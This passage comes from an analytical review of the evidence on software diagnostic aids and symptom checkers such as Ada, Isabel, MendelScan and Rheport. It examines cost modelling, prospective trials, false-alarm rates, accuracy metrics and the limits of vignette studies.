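The assumption leaves out, first, whether doctors open the program at all. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 36 articles on programs that suggest diagnoses. In one study, only 7.9% of clinicians with open access to one such program, Isabel, reported using it more than once a week. Newer software may be more popular, but access does not guarantee use. According to the Global Rare Disease Commission's *DxGPT*, the health service in Madrid, a region of about seven million people, built a diagnostic aid into the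 electronic records of all its primary care practices. Just over 30 doctors were using it daily, and they had diagnosed 20 cases.

A doctor who opens the program may still ignore a correct suggestion. Riches and colleagues found two studies in which this happened, and a third in which doctors who consulted a program dropped the correct diagnosis from their own list in about 6% of cases. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021) describes a randomised study in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a list of AI suggestions. Those with the list were right in 57.4% of cases and those without it in 56.3%. Doctors given a list that contained the right disease still missed the diagnosis in 14 of 88 attempts.

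Then someone has to confirm the disease. Willmen, Willmen and colleagues (2023), in *Rare diseases*, looked at how this was done for 78 patients at the Hannover clinic. Confirmation usually required antibody tests, biopsies, genetic tests or a PET-CT scan. Even with the patients' earlier results and a hospital's equipment, the expert took an average of 55 days from the first appointment to the diagnosis. The median was 5.5 days, so most patients had a quick answer and a few waited a long time. These figures do not include the wait for the first appointment.

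The cost study counts some of these necessary tests as savings. Genetic testing made up 18% of the total cost for the 15 patients who had it, or about €2,200 each, and the expert had ordered nearly all of it. If Ada DX named the disease before the genetic test, the calculation ends there and leaves out the cost of the test. A doctor who took the suggestion seriously would still have had to order the test, only earlier.

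The expert centre spent an average of €2,357 on each of the 54 patients with long searches, which allows a rough correction. If confirming an earlier suggestion had cost the same amount, the cost with a first-place suggestion would have been €8,208 instead of €5,851, and the saving would have been 6% instead of 33%. This probably overcorrects, because for some patients the suggestion came after the referral, so the €5,851 already includes some of the expert's fees. The 2023 study also found that 31 of the 78 patients had already had the decisive tests elsewhere and lacked only someone who could interpret them. A program that named the disease might have helped such patients a lot.

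Some diseases would not yet have been recognisable, as Ronicke and colleagues warned, and doctors would have had no way of confirming others. The cost study gives the example of the human genome, which scientists did not finish decoding until 2003, so in the older cases a doctor could not have ordered the genetic test that later confirmed the diagnosis, whatever the software suggested.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the cost of wrong suggestions. Ada DX displayed a list of diseases at every visit, and a doctor who investigated the right one might well have investigated others first. Whether diagnostic aids raise or lower the number of tests is unclear. Willmen and colleagues cite an observational study of DXplain in which hospital costs fell. Riches and colleagues report the same study, but also a randomised study of another program in primary care, in which laboratory testing and total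 use of resources went up.

*Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool* (Buendia, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot of MendelScan, software that searches family doctors' records for signs of rare diseases. The software flagged 227 of 68,705 patients in England. Doctors working for the company reviewed these, kept 75 and sent 36 reports to the practices before the pandemic and a reorganisation interfered. The practices gave feedback on 28 reports and considered nine of the suggested diagnoses reasonable. Of these nine patients, three had a normal blood test, one had a negative genetic test, two were waiting for a letter from a cardiologist, and three had no recorded outcome. Feedback on the patients took between one and eight months, and the pilot had not confirmed any new diagnoses by the time the researchers reported. It was a small test of whether the process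 could work, so it does not show that MendelScan fails to find patients, but it does show how much work comes between a flag and a diagnosis.

### From time advantage to time saved

An invented example shows how much it matters to assume that a suggestion equals a diagnosis. Suppose that ten patients have time advantages of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24 and 60 months. The median is 3 months, as in the Hannover study. The mean is 10.8 months, which is the average time the software saves these patients under that assumption.

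Now suppose that doctors use the software half the time and act on a correct suggestion 40% of the time. Confirmation is possible in 80% of the cases where they act, and takes one month. Patients with an advantage of zero lose nothing, because their doctors make the diagnosis as before. Subtracting the month leaves the other six with potential gains of 1, 3, 5, 11, 23 and 59 months.

| Step | Average months saved per patient |
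|---|---|
| Suggestion counts as a diagnosis | 10.8 |
| Confirmation takes one month | 10.2 |
| Doctors use the software half the time | 5.1 |
| They act on 40% of correct suggestions | 2.0 |
| Confirmation is possible 80% of the time | 1.6 |

In formula form, with t for each patient's time advantage in months:

average saving = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × average of max(t − 1, 0) = 0.16 × 10.2 ≈ 1.6 months

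Even 1.6 months overstates the time saved for a typical patient. The six patients who could gain time each have a 16% chance of an earlier diagnosis, so on average about one patient in ten is diagnosed sooner and the other nine see no change. More than half of the expected saving comes from one patient, who could be diagnosed 60 months sooner. Without that patient's gain, the average would be 0.7 months.

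The percentages are made up, and the example is pessimistic in giving each patient a single chance, since someone who waits five years sees many doctors. If the software suggested the disease at five visits, and each doctor had an independent 20% chance of using it and acting, the chance that at least one would do so is 67%. But a diagnosis at a later visit would save less time, and the chances are unlikely to be independent, because Willmen and colleagues noticed in the Hannover files that doctors often copied a wrong diagnosis from a colleague's letter without questioning it.

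### False alarms and the missing control group

The cost study has no control group, so it cannot include the cost of false alarms. For the Ada DX study, Ronicke and colleagues had estimated how often the software wrongly suggested the study's rare diseases, using 1,246 internal medicine cases from Ada Health's own test collection. Of these, 693 came from the medical literature and 553 were idealised descriptions of how a disease typically looks at diagnosis. The software wrongly listed one of the rare diseases among its top five suggestions in 16.7% of cases and in first place in 1.61%. The researchers described this as a low rate.

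It may be low for a list that a doctor glances at, but it is high for diseases that hardly anyone has. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 people have one of the study's diseases, and that Ada DX finds them as often as it did at the Hannover patients' first visits, which was 33.3% for the top five and 16.1% for first place. Suppose also that the percentages of false positives are shares of people without the diseases. Then, if doctors entered all 100,000 people:

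| | Top-5 suggestion | First-place suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags among 100 people with a disease | 33 | 16 |
| False flags among 99,900 people without one | 16,683 | 1,608 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 100 |

Family doctors in the MendelScan pilot spent 10 to 30 minutes reviewing each report. At that rate, doctors would spend 17 to 50 hours following up first-place flags for each correct one.

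These figures are only illustrative. The 100 in 100,000 is invented. The false-positive rates come from cases that Ada Health also uses to check and improve its software, so they could be lower than the rates in new patients. Many of the cases describe a disease at the point of diagnosis, when the findings are fairly specific, whereas tiredness and sore joints at a first visit fit many more diseases. The Hannover patients were an unusual selection, and the company had prepared the software for their diseases.

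A more important objection is that nobody would enter the whole population. Doctors would probably use the software for patients who puzzle them, and more of these patients have a rare disease. At the same hit rates and false-positive rates, more of the flags would then be correct:

| People with one of the diseases | Correct top-5 flags | Correct first-place flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
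| 1 in 100 | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 53% |

So the same software could be a nuisance in a general practice and useful in a clinic for unexplained inflammation. We cannot determine from the test cases which row applies to the places where doctors would use it.

In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, the developers of MendelScan tested 42 algorithms for 34 rare diseases on the records of people with the diseases and of two million randomly selected British patients, who served as controls. The median specificity was 99.9966%, or about three false flags per 100,000 people. But after adjusting for how rare the diseases are, the developers estimated that only about 3% of flagged patients would have the disease. They point out that the English health service accepts a similar figure for urgent cancer referrals, so 3% may be good enough. However, the algorithms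 achieved this specificity by flagging only patients with very distinctive records, and the median algorithm found just 3.8% of the people who had the disease. A tool that aims to catch a third of patients at their first visit, as Ada DX did, will almost certainly raise many more false alarms.

### Deciding whether a trial is worth running

The best defence of the cost study is that economists often model a product before anyone has tested it on patients. *Using early health economic modeling to inform medical innovation development*, for example, describes a model of a robotic sock for people recovering from a stroke. Researchers built the model before the sock's first trial because the inventor wanted to know whether the sock could be worth its price, which features mattered most for that, and what data the trial should collect. *Decision Analytic Modeling for Global Clinical Trial Planning*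 describes similar modelling for a proposed trial of early tuberculosis treatment in HIV patients in Uganda.

A model that assumes everything goes right can be useful because it gives a ceiling on savings. If perfect use of Ada DX had saved only €50 per patient in doctors' fees, a trial to show that it saves money would have little point. For patients with long searches, the ceiling was €2,905 with a first-place suggestion and €4,317 with a top-5 suggestion, which is enough to justify further study. Doctors' fees are also only part of the potential benefit, since patients would mainly care about getting the right treatment sooner.

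However, the Hannover researchers estimated only the maximum saving. They did not vary their assumptions to see which ones the savings depended on, which would help someone design a trial. The figures above allow a crude version of that analysis. With 100 affected people per 100,000, top-5 suggestions could save at most about €432,000 in fees. Following up each of the 16,683 false flags with €26 of tests would cancel that saving. First-place suggestions would save less, about €291,000 at most, but doctors could spend up to €180 on each false flag before the saving was gone. A trial of such software should therefore record what doctors do about wrong suggestions, and should probably show them fewer suggestions.

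*Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (2025) explains value-of-information analysis, a method economists use to decide how large a trial should be. Researchers compare the cost of recruiting more patients with the benefit of being less uncertain about which option is better. They need a prior estimate of how much the diagnostic aid helps, with a realistic range around it. The Hannover studies provide a starting point for the upper end of that range and almost nothing for the lower end.

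In the 2021 paper, the researchers recommended prospective studies to investigate the savings further, although they also wrote in their conclusion that the study "showed" that diagnostic aids can achieve significant savings. In 2023, the Hannover group asked for a prospective study of how such systems affect diagnosis once medical practices use them.

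## Ada's software tested on patients as they arrived

Researchers had already tested Ada Health's software on new patients in two studies when the Hannover group asked for a prospective study in 2023. A team in Basel tested the prototype for doctors on 20 emergency patients, and a German team gave the company's public app to 600 people with joint and muscle complaints. Both teams enrolled patients before anyone had settled on a diagnosis, so they also included people whose illness turned out to be ordinary or stayed unclear.

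### Twenty breathless patients in Basel

Timiliotis, Blümke and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Diagnostic Decision Support System for Medical Professionals*, recruited adults who came to the emergency department of University Hospital Basel with shortness of breath between May and August 2020. Breathlessness has many possible causes, from heart failure to infections. The researchers wanted only patients who were likely to be admitted. Of the 33 they considered, 11 went home and two refused to take part, leaving 20 people aged 54 to 93.

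A study doctor followed each patient through the hospital stay without taking part in the treatment, and entered the findings into the software. The treating doctors never saw its suggestions. Testing an aid on current patients in this way is called silent running. It is safe, and it prevents the software from influencing the diagnosis that researchers later use to score it. But it cannot show what doctors would have done with the suggestions.

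The study doctor entered each case as it stood at the end of the emergency stay, and again with everything known at discharge from the hospital. Later, a doctor who had worked for Ada Health entered the cases a third time. Three doctors independently compared the software's probability list with the treating doctors' main diagnosis, and the researchers averaged their verdicts:

| Entry | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top five |
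|---|---|---|
| End of the emergency stay | 18% | 57% |
| Discharge from hospital | 35% | 75% |
| Re-entry by the former Ada employee | 40% | 80% |
| Average of the three | 30% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives averages of 30% and 70%, which do not describe any single moment in a patient's stay. The figures from the end of the emergency stay are the lowest, and they matter most to a doctor who still has to decide what to do. The averages also include the re-entry, which no hospital would have in practice. Without it, they would be about 27% and 66%.

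The study had only 20 patients, so these percentages are imprecise. A result of 14 out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate between about 46% and 88%. Timiliotis and colleagues say they were testing feasibility and did not set out to validate the software's accuracy. Ada Health paid for part of the study, and five of the eight authors had worked for the company or held shares in it.

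For half the patients in the Basel study, the first entry in the treating doctors' list was a complaint or a set of possibilities rather than a proper diagnosis, mostly at the end of the emergency stay. The researchers write that they could not judge the software in those cases, yet their percentages cover all 20 patients. The Hannover researchers avoided this problem by excluding patients with uncertain diagnoses. But a doctor in an emergency department would consult an aid while the diagnosis is uncertain, when there may be nothing reliable to score the aid against.

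### Up to two hours of data entry per patient

The study doctor took between an hour and a half and two hours to enter a case, longer than any emergency doctor could spend on each patient. The software needed practically everything in the patient's record, and the right term was not always easy to find. For example, to record orthopnoea (breathlessness when lying flat), the doctor first had to choose "dyspnoea" and then specify when it occurred.

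In all 20 cases, some test results and parts of the medical history had no matching entry in the software, which also did not accept information about medication. A patient whose symptoms had improved because of a drug would therefore look less ill than they were. The final diagnosis was missing from the software's knowledge base in four of the 20 cases, so the software could have named at most 80% of the diagnoses exactly. The Basel researchers noted these gaps but did not fill them, whereas Ada's doctors had filled such gaps during the Hannover study.

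The re-entry was meant to show how much the results depend on the user. The former Ada employee knew the software's vocabulary and worked from the finished cases and a list of findings that the study doctor had been unable to enter. With the employee's entries, Ada ranked the correct diagnosis first for eight patients and in the top five for 16, compared with seven and 15 with the study doctor's entries at discharge. Timiliotis and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the software "had a large impact on accuracy", but a gain of one patient on each measure is small. Part of it could also come from hindsight, since the cases were already finished.

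Stronger evidence comes from two individual cases, in which the software made accurate suggestions only if the user knew the software's exact name for a finding. The study doctor was also unhurried and well prepared, and collected findings with a checklist. A hurried doctor would probably do worse, but the study did not include one.

The prototype could also suggest what to check next, a possible advantage that the Hannover study could not test. The Basel study doctor rarely used these suggestions because their ranking often did not match the way a doctor examines a patient. This was one doctor's experience with an unfinished prototype, but it does not suggest that the feature would have improved the Hannover results.

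Timiliotis and colleagues recommend that such software take its data directly from the hospital's electronic records. Newer aids based on language models also accept ordinary sentences, so users don't have to search for the right term. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised study of 82 doctors in which those with such an aid took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those without, but were no more accurate. The doctors worked from short written cases, so these times exclude collecting the findings.

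### Six hundred people referred to a rheumatologist

With a symptom checker, patients enter the data instead of doctors. The German study tested one in people who might have an inflammatory rheumatic disease. In these diseases, which include rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system causes inflammation in the joints or other tissues. Early treatment can prevent permanent damage, but rheumatologists are scarce, and most people referred to them turn out to have something else. A tool that identified which patients need a rheumatologist would help everyone waiting to see one.

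Knitza (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Mobile AI-Based Symptom Checker*, reports results for 600 patients at three German clinics, whose doctors had referred them because they suspected an inflammatory disease. While waiting for their appointment, the patients completed two tools:

- Ada's public app asks questions that depend on the previous answers, and then lists up to five possible diseases. It took a median of 7 minutes.
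- Rheport is a fixed questionnaire of 23 questions that gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights. German practices already use it to hand out appointments. A score of at least 1 entitles the patient to one, and a higher score to an earlier one.

The rheumatologist's final diagnosis served as the reference, and 214 of the 600 patients had an inflammatory disease. Ada's answer counted as correct for these patients if it listed any inflammatory rheumatic disease, even the wrong one. These are the results, with an imaginary tool in the last row that calls nobody ill:

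| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, first suggestion | 52% | 68% | 48% | 63% |
| Ada, full list | 66% | 54% | 44% | 58% |
| Rheport | 62% | 47% | 39% | 52% |
| Nobody is ill | 0% | 100% | – | 64% |

Accuracy here is the share of all 600 patients whom the tool classified correctly. The imaginary tool scores higher on this measure than the real ones, although it would not help any patient.

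### Why plain accuracy misleads

The numbers behind Ada's full list make the problem easier to see. They follow, to within rounding, from the published percentages:

| | Inflammatory disease | No inflammatory disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada lists one | 141 | 178 | 319 |
| Ada lists none | 73 | 208 | 281 |
| Total | 214 | 386 | 600 |

Ada was right about 141 people with a disease and 208 without one, which makes 349 of 600, or 58%. Calling nobody ill is right about all 386 people without a disease, which makes 64%. In general, with p again for the share of people who have the disease:

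accuracy = sensitivity × p + specificity × (1 − p)

Prevalence (p) was 0.36 in these clinics, so specificity counted for almost twice as much as sensitivity. The rarer the disease, the higher the accuracy of a tool that never flags anyone. If 1 person in 100 is ill, such a tool would be 99% accurate. The formula also gives a missed case of rheumatoid arthritis the same weight as an unnecessary appointment, though few patients would consider them equally bad.

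If a tool flags people at random, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, however many people it flags. Rheport's added up to 109%, and Ada's to 120% for both the first suggestion and the full list, so both tools were better than guessing, but not by much. Compared with the first suggestion, Ada's full list raised sensitivity by 14 percentage points and lowered specificity by 14, so it found more of the ill patients but also flagged more of the others.

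If the clinics had used Ada's full list to decide whom to see, they would have saved 281 appointments, but 73 of the people turned away would have had an inflammatory disease, about a third of all those who had one. Turning away 281 people at random would have excluded about 100 people with such a disease, so the app would have missed about 27 fewer. That benefit is real but small, and no clinic would accept missing 73 patients.

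The results look weaker still if the app has to name the right disease. Its full list included the correct diagnosis for 44 of 69 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, but only 25 of 65 with spondyloarthritis, a group of diseases that often affect the spine. In an interim report on the first 164 patients, *Accuracy, patient-perceived usability, and acceptance of two symptom checkers (Ada and Rheport)* (Knitza, Mohn and colleagues, 2021), Ada's full list contained at least one inflammatory disease for 29 of the 54 patients who had one, but the correct disease for only 14. Listing the wrong inflammatory disease may not matter for a referral, because the same specialist treats all of them, but it probably matters for a patient reading the list at home.

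Ada's sensitivity rose from 54% in the interim report to 66% in the final one, probably largely because a greater share of the ill patients had rheumatoid arthritis, the disease Ada recognised best. Only 5 of the 54 ill patients in the interim report had it, compared with 69 of the 214 in the full study. The same software can score higher or lower depending on which diseases the patients have.

### A randomised order of tools

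The German study is a randomised controlled trial, but the researchers randomised only the order in which patients used the tools. Half started with Ada and the other half with Rheport, because answering one set of questions might influence how people answer the next. Everyone used both tools and saw the rheumatologist at the appointment they already had, so the trial can't show whether the tools helped patients.

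The trial therefore had no group without the tools, so it could not measure whether they shortened the wait, changed the treatment or improved anyone's health. It belongs at level 2 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, like the Hannover study, but has the advantage of having measured accuracy prospectively in a large group that included people without the disease. The order in which patients used the app was randomized and made little difference. Ada's full list was 61% accurate when patients used the app first and 56% when they used it second.

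Two features of the trial may have inflated the tools' measured accuracy. Patients could get help with the questions from staff, which they would not have at home. According to the interim report, they could also discuss the results with their rheumatologist. If a suggestion influenced the final diagnosis, the app was partly judged against its own output. This could not happen in Basel, where the treating doctors never saw the suggestions.

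### How much symptoms can show

Knitza suggests that the tools did poorly because they had much less information than a doctor. A rheumatologist examines the joints and has blood tests and scans, while the app has only the patient's answers. Knitza cites an earlier study in which experienced rheumatologists, given only a patient's medical history, correctly judged whether the patient had an inflammatory disease in just 14% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret, because random guessing would do better on a yes-or-no question. Presumably the study counted only judgements that the doctors were sure of. Still, it supports the idea that a conversation about symptoms is seldom enough for a confident diagnosis.

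More recent work on Rheport supports the explanation only in part. *Machine learning improves online self-referral for inflammatory rheumatic diseases* (Bamberger, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) compared the current Rheport score with machine-learning models that learned their own weights for the answers, using questionnaires from 1,333 patients whose diagnosis a rheumatologist had confirmed. The comparison used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Rheport scored 0.585 and the best combination of models scored 0.815.

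The models did better with blood test results, scoring 0.828 for patients who had reported either of two common blood markers of inflammation and 0.786 for those who had reported neither. Even 0.786 is far better than Rheport's score, so the patients' answers contained information that Rheport did not use well. Symptoms may be a weak basis for a diagnosis, but the weights that experts had chosen were also poor. It is unclear whether the same is true of Ada, which works differently.

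This test was also retrospective, and the researchers warn that they may have overestimated the improvement because they chose and tested the models on the same patients. Even the improved models would send many people to a rheumatologist unnecessarily. When set to catch 95% of the ill patients, they also flagged 582 of the 858 others, compared with 779 for Rheport.

Bamberger and colleagues also summarise a 2025 prospective study of a newer version of Rheport, which asks for more blood results. Its sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 42%. The sum, 115%, is slightly higher than in the earlier trial, although the patients were different. These figures still measure only accuracy. Since practices already book appointments through Rheport, a trial could assign some patients to this route and others to the usual one, and compare how soon they start treatment.

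The way patients reached the clinic also helps explain the modest results. Knitza calls the low accuracy "all the more alarming" because doctors had already selected these patients, so the disease was common among them. That argument holds for the positive predictive value but not for specificity. The patients without an inflammatory disease were there because their complaints resembled one, which made them unusually hard to distinguish from those who had it. Specificity might well be higher among ordinary users with a sore knee.

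The positive predictive value would almost certainly be lower, though. Bamberger and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the population has one of these diseases. If Ada's full list kept its sensitivity and specificity at that prevalence, only about 4% of the people it flagged would have one.

### What the Hannover result can be compared with

Both studies produced lower figures than the Hannover study, and it is tempting to treat the difference as the cost of testing on real arrivals. The studies differ in too many other ways for that:

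| | Hannover | Basel | German rheumatology trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Prototype for doctors, with diseases added during the test | Prototype for doctors | Public app |
| Who entered the findings | Someone who knew the diagnosis | A study doctor who followed the patient | The patient |
| Patients | 93 with confirmed rare diseases | 20 with breathlessness | 600 referred, of whom 386 had no inflammatory disease |
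| Correct answer | The exact disease | A match in the opinion of three doctors | Any inflammatory rheumatic disease |

The closest comparison is between the Hannover and Basel studies. In both, the researchers checked the first entry on the software's probability list after the doctors had made their diagnosis. It was correct for 89% of the Hannover patients and 35% of the Basel patients. But the software did poorly in both studies with patients who had several illnesses at once, as many on a general ward do, and only the Hannover study had a knowledge base prepared for its patients. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the prospective design.

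False-alarm rates are also hard to compare. In the German trial, Ada's full list wrongly flagged 46% of the people without an inflammatory disease, whereas Ronicke and colleagues had estimated a rate of 16.7% from Ada's own test cases. The 46% covers any inflammatory disease, including fairly common ones, while the 16.7% covers only the rare diseases from the Hannover study.

The Basel study gives a realistic estimate of how long data entry takes and how much is missing from the software if nobody prepares it for the patients. The German trial shows how often the app raises false alarms in real patients, at least in rheumatology clinics. Neither of these newer studies measured how early the software named a disease, so the three-month median advantage found in Hannover remains unconfirmed.

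The closest comparison with the Hannover study comes from 12 patients in the interim report who had illnesses of the kind that the Hannover clinic specialises in. Eight had a connective tissue disease and four had inflamed blood vessels. Ada's full list included the correct disease for only one of the 12. The group is too small to prove much, and these patients entered their own symptoms into a different product, but the result gives no reason to assume that the public app would perform as well as the software did in Hannover.

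### The app in emergency departments

In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues (2024) tested Ada's app on emergency patients at a hospital in Erlangen. They hid the app's results from patients and staff and had doctors compare its suggestions with the discharge diagnosis. Among 437 patients, Ada's first five suggestions included the identical diagnosis in 27% of cases, and an identical or plausible one in 75%. Counting plausible diagnoses thus nearly tripled the result. The three doctors in Basel had no fixed rule for a match, so their percentages could reflect a strict or a generous standard.

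In the Erlangen study, 88% of the patients called Ada easy or very easy to use, but 26% asked the staff for help with it.

It is less clear how the app compares with doctors. Knitza and colleagues cite a study of patients with abdominal pain in which Ada's suggestions included the discharge diagnosis in 52% of cases, while the emergency doctors were right in 81%. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, a small study in an American emergency department, found no significant difference between Ada's top five suggestions and the diagnoses of the study's doctors. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this is weak evidence that the app is as good as a doctor.

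In *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2025) randomised access to Ada among 442 people with less urgent complaints at two emergency departments and an emergency practice in Berlin. Half used Ada before seeing the doctor, who received a printed report, and the others had usual care. Ada Health had no part in the trial.

The main outcome was patients' satisfaction with their contact with the doctor, on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged 78.5 with the app and 80.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Although satisfaction was no higher with the app, 40% of the patients who used it thought it had improved the contact, so such impressions are weak evidence of an effect. Doctors also rated the time to diagnosis similarly in the two groups, but these ratings were opinions, not measured times.

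The researchers did not check whether the diagnoses were correct, so the trial cannot show whether the app made them more accurate. It does show that doctors may not see a good suggestion, since they reported looking at the printout for only 60% of patients, even though staff had made sure they had it.

Doctors who do look at the suggestions may not benefit either. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised four Swiss emergency departments to alternating periods with and without Isabel Pro, an aid for doctors. Nurses reminded the doctors to use it. Within 14 days, 18% of the 1,204 patients had a sign of a possible diagnostic problem, such as a changed diagnosis or an unplanned return to a doctor, and the share was the same with and without the software.

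## Symptom checkers tested on written cases

About half of the research on the accuracy of symptom checkers involves no patients. Researchers type written cases, called vignettes, into every checker and compare the results with an answer key written by doctors. The key covers the diagnosis, the disposition (the recommended course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance), or both. As in the Hannover study, the answer to each case is already known, but here the patients are often invented. The big advantage is that every checker gets exactly the same cases, which is hard to arrange with real patients because few would agree to enter their symptoms into one checker after another.

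### The first audit

In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free checkers on 45 written cases. Fifteen were emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lungs. Another 15 needed a doctor but not urgently, such as a middle-ear infection, and 15 were suitable for self-care, such as a cold. Most later studies have copied this procedure. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) explain that the cases came from medical textbooks and similar sources, and that two doctors independently judged what each patient should do, then discussed their disagreements.

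| What the checkers got right | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 34% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first 20 | 58% |
| Correct disposition, all cases | 57% |
| Correct disposition, emergencies | 80% |
| Correct disposition, non-urgent cases | 55% |
| Correct disposition, self-care cases | 33% |

The checkers usually recognised emergencies, but advised seeing a doctor in most cases of a cold or similar complaint. Individual checkers recommended the right level of care in 33% to 78% of cases. A checker that sent every case to the emergency department would also have scored 33%, because a third of the cases were emergencies.

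### Eight apps and seven general practitioners

*How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) compared eight apps with seven British general practitioners on 200 written cases. Sixteen of the 17 authors listed Ada Health as their affiliation. Three doctors, two of them Ada employees, wrote 136 of the cases. The other 64 came from transcripts of real calls to NHS Direct, a former telephone advice service. Separate panels of outside doctors set the correct diagnosis and level of care for each case.

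The general practitioners questioned a doctor who played the patient over the phone, and eight other doctors typed the cases into the apps. The people who decided whether an answer matched the key did not know which app or doctor it came from. These are the results for the general practitioners and four of the apps. The fourth column follows from the two before it:

| | Cases for which it suggested a condition | Correct in the first three, all 200 cases | Correct in the first three, answered cases only | "Safe" urgency advice |
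|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | – | 82% | – | 97% |
| Ada | 99% | 71% | 71% | 97% |
| Buoy | 89% | 43% | 49% | 80% |
| Babylon | 52% | 32% | 62% | 95% |
| Symptomate | 62% | 28% | 45% | 98% |

Some apps turned away children or pregnant women, or did not recognise the complaint. Babylon ranks sixth of the eight apps if unanswered cases count as failures, and second if they are excluded. Gilbert and colleagues prefer the first method, which makes sense for someone choosing an app for a whole population. The second is more useful to a healthy adult who only wants to know whether to trust the answer on the screen.

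The safety figures need careful interpretation because advice counted as safe if it was correct, too cautious, or no more than one level too low on a six-level urgency scale. An app that told everyone to call an ambulance would therefore score 100% for safety. Telling people who needed an emergency department to see a family doctor within four hours would also count as safe.

The general practitioners' first diagnosis was correct 15 percentage points less often on the cases from real calls than on the cases the team had written. Ada's accuracy was also substantially lower on the real calls, but another app, Mediktor, did slightly better on them.

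Ada also came first in an audit by researchers outside the company, *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021). Ada ranked the correct diagnosis first in 72% of 50 vignettes, compared with an average of 38% for the checkers that offered a diagnosis. But 44 of the 50 vignettes were Semigran's and had been public since 2015, so any developer could have used them to check and improve an app.

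### Three reviews and one misleading range

Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reviewed ten studies that covered 48 checkers. The studies' average accuracy ranged from 19% to 38% for ranking the correct diagnosis first and from 49% to 90% for triage advice.

The 90% in the 49–90% range of triage figures comes from Gilbert and colleagues and is the average share of advice that was safe, not the share that was correct. Readers could easily take it to mean that the best checkers are right nine times out of ten. Without it, the highest triage figure is 67%, from a study that tested a single checker on eye conditions.

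The same checker's scores also varied widely between studies. WebMD ranked the correct diagnosis first in 3% of cases in a study of emergency patients with hepatitis C, and in 53% in an Australian vignette audit. Symptomate had the lowest score of the eight apps in Gilbert's study, at 18%, and the highest in the Australian audit, at 61%. Gilbert's study counted unanswered cases as failures, but without them Symptomate would still have scored only about 29%.

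*Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, 2023) reviewed 14 studies and found triage accuracy unsatisfactory in 9 of the 13 that measured it. Seven of the 14 used vignettes, and several of these reused or adapted Semigran's cases, so the studies are not fully independent. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025) also took 90% of its 51 cases from earlier evaluations.

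The most recent of the three reviews compared checkers with the people who might use them. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, included 19 studies of self-triage, which means deciding for oneself whether and where to seek care:

| | Correct self-triage decisions |
|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 11.5–90.0% |
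| Large language models | 57.8–76.0% |
| Laypeople without help | 47.3–62.4% |

The review neither recommends nor discourages using symptom checkers in general, which seems right given the first row. The third row gives the most important comparison for users. Doctors do better than checkers, but someone at home deciding whether to open an app is not choosing between the app and a doctor on the phone.

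Symptom checkers and laypeople can be almost equally accurate at triage. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021), 91 American adults triaged Semigran's 45 cases correctly 60.9% of the time, compared with 58% for 15 checkers on the same cases. The checkers were better at recognising emergencies, identifying 80.6% of them while the participants identified 67.5%.

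### Why vignettes mislead

One of Semigran's cases describes a man with a painful, swollen eye and "localized tenderness to palpation and erythema" on the lower eyelid. Someone has examined this man and chosen the details that matter for the diagnosis. At home, he might type "sore red eye" and not think to mention that he has no allergies. Doctors usually write vignettes after the diagnosis, using information a patient wouldn't have and terms a patient wouldn't use. Some cases also describe problems that hardly anyone would look up. Kopka and Feufel give the example of recurring mouth ulcers, which people recognise once they have had them.

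A checker may also ask about something that the vignette does not mention, and the person typing has to decide what to answer. Doctors tend to use clinical judgement, while laypeople guess or skip the question. *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes* (2022) compared the results that different people got from the same cases. Their agreement on triage had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker's scores also improved significantly when the researchers replaced the original answer key with one that a panel of doctors had agreed on, so some of its apparent mistakes reflected disagreement about the correct answer.

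Finally, the score depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that checker A gets 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones right, while checker B gets 75% and 50%. Two researchers each test both checkers on 100 vignettes:

| | 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones | 40 easy cases and 60 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 78% | 54% |
| Checker B | 70% | 60% |

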